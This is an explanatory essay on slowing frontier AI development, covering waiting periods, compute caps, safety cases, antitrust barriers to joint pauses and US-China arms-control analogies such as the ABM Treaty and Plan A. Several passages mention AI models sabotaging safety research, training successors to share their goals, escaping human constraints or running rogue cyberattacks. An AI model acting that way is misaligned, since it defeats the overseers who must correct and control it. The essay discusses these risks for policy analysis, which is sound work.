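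Bank supervision does seem to help on average. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, then economists at the New York Fed, compared similar banks, some of which received more of their supervisors' time simply because they were among the largest in their district. Those banks made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Scandals alone make supervision look worse than it is, because the failures it prevents go unnoticed.

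Bank supervisors also have legal powers that METR lacks. They work for the government and can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas a company can tell an evaluator it has invited to leave. A law could require companies to admit evaluators. It could also require that evaluators be rotated before they grow too close to their hosts, and that they report serious problems to an agency within a fixed time. The drawback of rotation is that few people understand frontier AI development well, and a newcomer needs months to learn how a company works.

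### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a new, stronger model to improve later ones. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors and people can't follow what is happening.

A simplified example shows why even a short wait adds up. Suppose each new model takes six months of work at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. The table compares progress with no wait and with a wait of two and a half months.

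| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 10.25 | 1.25 months |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 13 | 2.5 months |
| Fourth | Month 11.25 | Month 14.5 | 3.25 months |

The second model arrives late because researchers spend two and a half months working at the old speed. The third is even later because its developers started late and had to wait for the second. By the fourth, the total delay is longer than the waiting period.

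The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has modelled the real proposals in much more detail. Lifland reports that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

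The second assumption matters because Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small upgrades, each too minor to trigger a wait. It could also keep training a model and use unfinished versions for research, unless the law defined when training ends. Even honest companies would need to decide which uses count. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a slow program may be improving a customer's product, the next model or both. Auditors would need access to internal records to enforce the rule.

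Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of white-collar work by about four. He also values it as practice for longer waits.

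Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. They argue that this would also delay when a model could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its own goals. But a longer wait also means a company gains more by cheating, because its researchers would otherwise be working with tools far weaker than the best ones it owns.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

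Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said it would wait longer if not satisfied by then. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the AI model it starts in January can use six more weeks of ideas and experiments. Both assessments can be right, because the delay may postpone Anthropic's next product by up to six weeks, which could lose it customers, but hardly changes when much more powerful AI arrives.

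All these estimates come from a model in which AI's contribution to AI research drives much of the progress. If AI contributes less than the forecasters assume, a waiting period would gain less time, but there would also be less acceleration to counter.

### Caps on computing power

Another approach limits how much computing power companies use for making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

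They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capabilities driven by AI's own research) by about a year, far longer than a 90-day wait would. They still think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

Leicht thinks such limits would be fairly easy to game. A company could hide some of its chips or rent more through a partner. It could also describe capability research as safety work, and much research is both. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with few exceptions. A company would then gain little by disguising valuable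 capability work, since its rivals could read it. But rivals and foreign states could also read the genuine safety work, including any part that helps them build stronger models.

A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. A company that lowers capability research from 64 to 15 per cent of its computing power cuts that research by about three-quarters. If its total computing power triples every year, the research will return to its original amount after about 16 months. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests avoiding this by setting the limit at a share of what companies spent at the end of 2026.

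Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that cutting companies' total computing power can reduce safety work as well as capability research. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capability research also avoids this problem, because companies could spend the freed computing power on safety.

### Approval based on a safety case

Waiting periods and computing caps slow safe and dangerous models alike. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, is meant to distinguish between them. The company would write one, outside auditors would examine it, and the company would have to stop if the auditors were not convinced. Amodei's call to block models whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards is similar.

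Westover objects that this would stop companies too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Requiring approval for release also wouldn't prevent a hostile state from stealing the methods for building a dangerous model, which a company might develop without ever releasing one. If a bad test result can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one.

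His other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while everyone around them wanted to continue. He expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

This has happened in aviation, an industry with far more experience. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire hazard, but the people preparing and checking it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its 30-year record.

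Lifland and colleagues had nevertheless described a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system if governments had time to prepare it. It would reward companies for choosing safer methods, which a cap on computing power does not. They gave the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that used its full allowance every month would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, so even a well-run system could permit a lot of danger if the limit were too high.

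Leicht wants to combine resource limits, safety requirements and limits on the speed of progress, introducing them in sequence. That seems more promising than choosing one, because a crude limit can give researchers time to develop the science that safety cases need. However, it would also give companies three sets of rules to lobby over.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for a law, but American competition law might stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which required proof of an agreement in the pricing cases, also covers agreements to produce less. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they treat agreements to restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering the justification.

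Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category. He examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but each will doubt that the others will stop. A formal agreement would remove that doubt but create legal risk, because the promises, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also the evidence a prosecutor would need. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

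Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the court would not let an industry argue otherwise. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves.

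The accord probably avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict anyone's output. An agreement that actually slowed development would need more protection. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

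The government has given competing companies a narrow defence against antitrust claims before. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let competitors coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic, under official supervision. That coordination was meant to increase supply, so using the same law to slow production would be hard to justify.

### Is pacing a cartel?

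Some critics think agreements to limit AI research deserve suspicion under antitrust law. Sacks has called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, an accusation he also made against Anthropic in 2025. Companies that all limit research at once save a great deal of money, keep their market positions, and need not fear that a rival will make their models obsolete. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay. Such a rise would be expected if investors thought restraint was profitable, but a one-day price change can have many causes, and Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

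The accusation is stronger against some measures than others. A percentage cap on computing power favours the largest companies, because 15 per cent of a huge stock of chips is still a lot. But a waiting period that applies only to the strongest models holds back the leaders while others catch up. Licensed testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. A cap would also differ from an ordinary cartel if companies used the freed chips to serve customers, because people could then buy more of today's AI, though better models would arrive later.

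Leicht adds a reason for people who favour rapid development to support pacing. If AI alarms politicians badly enough, they may shut companies down or take control of them, and a moderate limit on the pace of development could prevent that. The argument is sincere, and it also serves the industry's interest.

Some of Amodei's positions fit poorly with regulatory capture. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A company seeking capture would normally ask for protection from both state rules and lawsuits. But Anthropic gives up little by holding these positions until Congress acts, so its lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence of its aims.

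### Who should decide the pace?

Under most of these proposals, officials and experts would choose the speed of AI development, with advice from the companies. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would instead give that choice to residents selected by lot to resemble the population, who would hear evidence from all sides and then vote on recommendations. These residents would have no campaigns to fund and no industry careers to protect, so they would be harder to capture than a regulator. Setting the pace also means deciding how much risk people should accept for faster medical progress and economic growth, which expertise cannot settle.

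Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly would need the government to make a binding commitment before anyone knows what the assembly will recommend.

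Time is the harder problem. The Irish assembly spent five weekends over about five months on abortion, a subject its members already understood, and frontier models may change substantially in that time. An assembly could more realistically set the acceptable level of risk, or decide what evidence should trigger a slowdown, and leave an agency to apply its decision to each model. Whoever chose the expert witnesses would have considerable influence, and AI companies employ many of the people who know most about the technology.

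### Pausing instead of pacing

Some people think these measures are too timid. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz doubts that leading by example would work instead, because Anthropic's race to the top requires it to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

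Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. Others fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring a long "AI winter". On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

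Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange. She compares those who hold it to a person on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it.

Technologies can stall for a long time, however. American utilities almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, and construction has never returned to its earlier pace, though high costs had much to do with it. AI companies would be better placed to recover from a pause, because they could keep selling their existing models and investors would have some reason to stay. Still, if a pause lasted decades, many people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Extinction would kill those people and everyone else, so the fear that development would never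 restart is a good argument against a pause only for someone who thinks the danger is small or that a pause would not reduce it.

Much of the dispute is over how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could make a large difference. Lifland expects it will take many years to get the risk very low. A strict cap on computing power might provide roughly enough time if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, none of the domestic proposals would, because the United States is only months ahead of China and could not slow down for years on its own without losing that lead.

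## Limits agreed between rival states, from missile defence to AI

A slowdown that outlasted the American lead in AI would need China's agreement. No court or agency could enforce that agreement, so each government would have to be confident that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles.

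### Why a shield could be dangerous

Second-strike deterrence is the idea that a country will not launch a nuclear attack if its victim could still destroy it in reply. This depends on how many of the victim's missiles would survive a surprise attack and then reach their targets. A missile defence lowers that number, so a rival may see it as preparation for an attack even if its builders only want to protect their own cities.

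Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 of them. It believes the remaining 20 are enough to deter its enemy. The enemy then builds 15 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, so only 5 warheads would get through. To get 20 through again, the country needs 35 missiles to survive an attack. If an attack would still destroy four missiles in five, it needs 175 in total. The 15 interceptors have led the country to add 75 missiles, which gives the enemy a reason to want a bigger shield.

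Soviet leaders took years to accept this reasoning. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defences. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. His government signed the treaty five years later.

### What the treaty allowed

Each country could defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States defended silos in North Dakota, but shut the site down within months of completing it. Both countries also gave up missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

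The Soviet government would not admit inspectors, so each side relied mainly on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide from them. To make this workable, the negotiators limited things a satellite could see. A nationwide missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors.

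In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The dispute lasted six years, until Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later dismantled it.

### The gap the negotiators left

The treaty did not limit missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. In the example above, adding warheads is a much cheaper way to overcome the shield than building 75 new missiles. With two warheads on each missile, the 20 surviving missiles carry 40 warheads, and 25 get past the interceptors.

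Multiple warheads per missile also make a first strike more tempting. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, 100 single-warhead missiles can destroy 50 silos, but 100 missiles with three warheads each can destroy 150.

A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The United States was also ahead in putting several warheads on one missile and did not want to give that up. The Soviet Union soon caught up, and both countries' stocks of long-range warheads grew greatly during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the talks, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

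A limit on testing might have worked, because each side could observe the other's missile tests. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a halt to such tests, but the first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service that summer. The two countries did not agree to let inspectors check the number of warheads on missiles until 1991.

### The American withdrawal

Either the United States or Russia could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed to defend itself against attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The day after it ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

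Both countries' deployed warheads continued to fall for years, although supporters of the treaty had predicted a new arms race. The United States built only 44 long-range interceptors, too few to stop a Russian attack. Yet in 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as a response to the withdrawal. Russia seems to have worried less about the existing interceptors than about what the United States might build later without a limit.

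### Why the ozone layer was easier

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. Every country in the United Nations joined it, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes, so giving them up was fairly cheap. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a common fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The chemicals also offered no military advantage. Cheating could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, others traced much of them to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret AI project leaves no such trace, and nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that offers the same military and economic power without the danger.

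### AI and hidden missiles

AI could upset nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers protect their second-strike weapons partly by hiding them in submarines and on mobile land launchers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the fear that advanced AI could find and destroy these weapons, or create an impenetrable missile defence. For instance, a model might combine satellite images, radio signals and sonar recordings that no team of analysts could search in time. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computing were already making nuclear forces harder to hide.

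The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. For example, a navy can make its submarines quieter, and an army can deploy decoy launchers. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's weapons at once. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent, and a surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

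That calculation assumes that the attacker's chances against each submarine are independent, but a new way of detecting submarines might expose all ten together. Countries with small fleets have less protection even if the chances are independent, since the same attacker would succeed against both submarines in a fleet of two 81 per cent of the time.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do this reliably, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They also worry that a weaker state might automate its decision to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called the "dead hand", so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear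 weapons. But neither country can easily inspect the other's command software.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal between the United States and China is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

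*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains the steps of the deal, which starts with chips because training a frontier model takes vast numbers of them and few companies can design or make them. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
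3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can install and check monitoring equipment in the other's. This equipment would take another year or two to develop.

Companies could still train and sell models, but only below a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause the increases at about the level of the best human experts, and use models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Companies would have to publish their AI research, so that none could secretly pull ahead.

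In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring hardware would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the computing power the other had built under it, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each might hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or they might build new data centres in third countries. For example, the Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory. Like the ABM Treaty, the arrangement would deliberately leave both sides vulnerable.

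### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

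The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would be severe, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above ten times that maximum.

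Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, all 16 would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Someone secretly using the permitted number could therefore train a modest model, but training a banned one would be very slow.

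The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but think the ban would otherwise fail, because researchers have been cutting the number of calculations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what now takes 27 times as many. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

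A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose military or commercial secrets. Its authors concede that the political will for the proposal does not yet exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent.

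The AI Futures Project calls this kind of halt "Plan S". Lifland treats both Plan A and Plan S as acceptable outcomes of a negotiation, and one of Plan A's authors wrote online that Plan S might be better.

### Deterring rivals with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another without waiting for a treaty. If one country aggressively tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

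| Proposal | What it limits | How states check | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Capability, under a ceiling that both governments raise together | Chip tracing, monitored data centres, rival auditors, published research | Each side can destroy the other's newest computing power |
| Draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracing, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
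| Threat of sabotage | Attempts to dominate through AI, with no agreed threshold | Each state's own spies | Cyberattacks, possibly strikes on data centres |

The main advantage of sabotage is that it doesn't require rival states to trust each other. But a government that relies on it must act early, based on its spies' judgement of how dangerous a rival's project is, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. The rival may think its project is ordinary commercial research and regard the sabotage as the start of a war.

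Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that the target also adapts. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. A delay of some months might matter more in AI, where the leaders are only months apart. The attacks would still have to be repeated, and they would be harder if the target had moved its data centres under a mountain.

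### What happens if a deal collapses

Every agreement risks leaving the world worse off if it fails. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this risk for Plan A. While the deal lasted, companies would accumulate chips that they were not allowed to use at full strength. If it then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than one that started today.

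Knowledge would also accumulate under the deal. As *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that abandoned the deal could start using the banned algorithms almost at once.

Whether this is a good reason to reject the deal depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a deal, 2 per cent if a deal holds and 50 per cent if it collapses. The deal then lowers the risk only if its chance of holding is above 83 per cent. If the risk is instead 60 per cent without a deal and 80 per cent after a collapse, but still 2 per cent if the deal holds, a 26 per cent chance of holding is enough. People who think a catastrophe is likely without a deal should therefore accept an agreement that is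 much less likely to hold than people who do not.

The threat to destroy computing power is meant to deal with this problem. But if one government could disable its rival's data centres while protecting its own, it would gain by acting first. The threat would therefore need a second-strike capability, with kill switches that keep working after an attack, just as missiles must. Destroying chips would also leave the published algorithms intact.

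Alexander cites the short lives of past agreements as a reason not to delay forever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two. The draft agreement could need to last much longer, which makes it more vulnerable to a change of government or an unrelated dispute.

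### Where the talks stand

No government has agreed to limit how capable its AI may become. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They would also hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

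A hotline for AI incidents could be modelled on the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It could stop a state from mistaking a runaway AI agent's cyberattack for a deliberate one. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

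Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes a meeting with few breakthroughs, at which Xi said AI must develop under human control. Two weeks earlier, Beijing had dismissed the American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. This is unsurprising, since Amodei's essay had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. Trump opposed a slowdown too, because he wanted to keep the American lead.

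Chinese views vary, however. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the party would be unlikely to print it there if it considered the whole subject an American trick.

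Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Many governments could sign up to these principles, but they would not slow anyone's AI development.

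Governments needed 13 years of discussion to agree even to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which they did on 21 November at a UN conference in Geneva. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that nobody has decided whether they will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding text, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The ABM Treaty took only two and a half years to negotiate, but it needed the consent of just two governments.

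### Can inspectors count AI?

One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. A common reason is that missiles are easier to count than software. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

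Inspectors could count the hardware that AI software runs on. Large data centres resemble the radars limited by the ABM Treaty because they take a long time to build, use a lot of electricity and are visible from above. Chips are small enough to smuggle, but they come from a few factories. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

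Counting chips could nevertheless repeat the mistake over multiple warheads, when negotiators limited the launchers they could see and the number of warheads on each missile grew. Suppose a country hides 1.5 per cent of its chips, the share Plan A estimates inspectors would miss. If better methods keep tripling what each chip can achieve every year, in less than four years the hidden chips will be able to do as much as the country's entire original stock could at the start.

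The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to become decisive, but this estimate depends on slowing algorithmic progress. A reader of *AI 2040* objected online that Plan A requires researchers to publish their ideas, when it should stop those ideas from spreading. Somebody might discover a method that makes a superhuman model possible on ordinary computers, and then inspecting data centres would not help. A co-author replied that limiting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments secretly had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

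Neither plan fully solves this. Plan A would allow more dangerous knowledge in return for openness, while the draft agreement would allow policing of researchers, which would be easier to abuse. Both work better the earlier they start, since chips are spreading and getting more powerful. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may build large secret data centres once they recognise what AI could do for them.

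### Would delay reward the less scrupulous state?

A government that honestly slows its AI development could lose to one that only pretends to. The convention banning biological weapons, signed in 1972, the same year as the ABM Treaty, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia admitted to this only in 1992. Germ laboratories are small and have peaceful uses, so they resemble AI research more closely than missile silos do.

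The case is a strong argument against relying on promises. Both AI plans assume that each government will try to cheat, and are meant to keep any hidden project too small to win. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, restraint can last despite some secrecy if each side discovers cheating before its rival gains too much.

Supporters also argue that cheating would be irrational because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the cheater as well. This argument can deter only a government that believes in the danger. One that considers the risk small, or trusts its own engineers to manage it, may still see a secret project as a chance to win. The Qiushi essay is therefore encouraging, and Trump's remarks about keeping the lead are less so.

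Racing also carries risks for the more scrupulous state. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that an American sprint would provoke it to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also think that an agreement between the two countries would gain only a couple of years unless both countries enforced it on everyone else.

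Even with perfect inspections, the United States and China would still have to agree on who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The AI Futures Project replies that China is currently behind and would welcome an enforced tie, while American leaders might accept one if AI frightened them enough. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

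This bargaining problem was smaller in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the number of long-range missiles, so a freeze did not require either country to give up a large lead. But the United States led in multiple warheads and refused to limit them.
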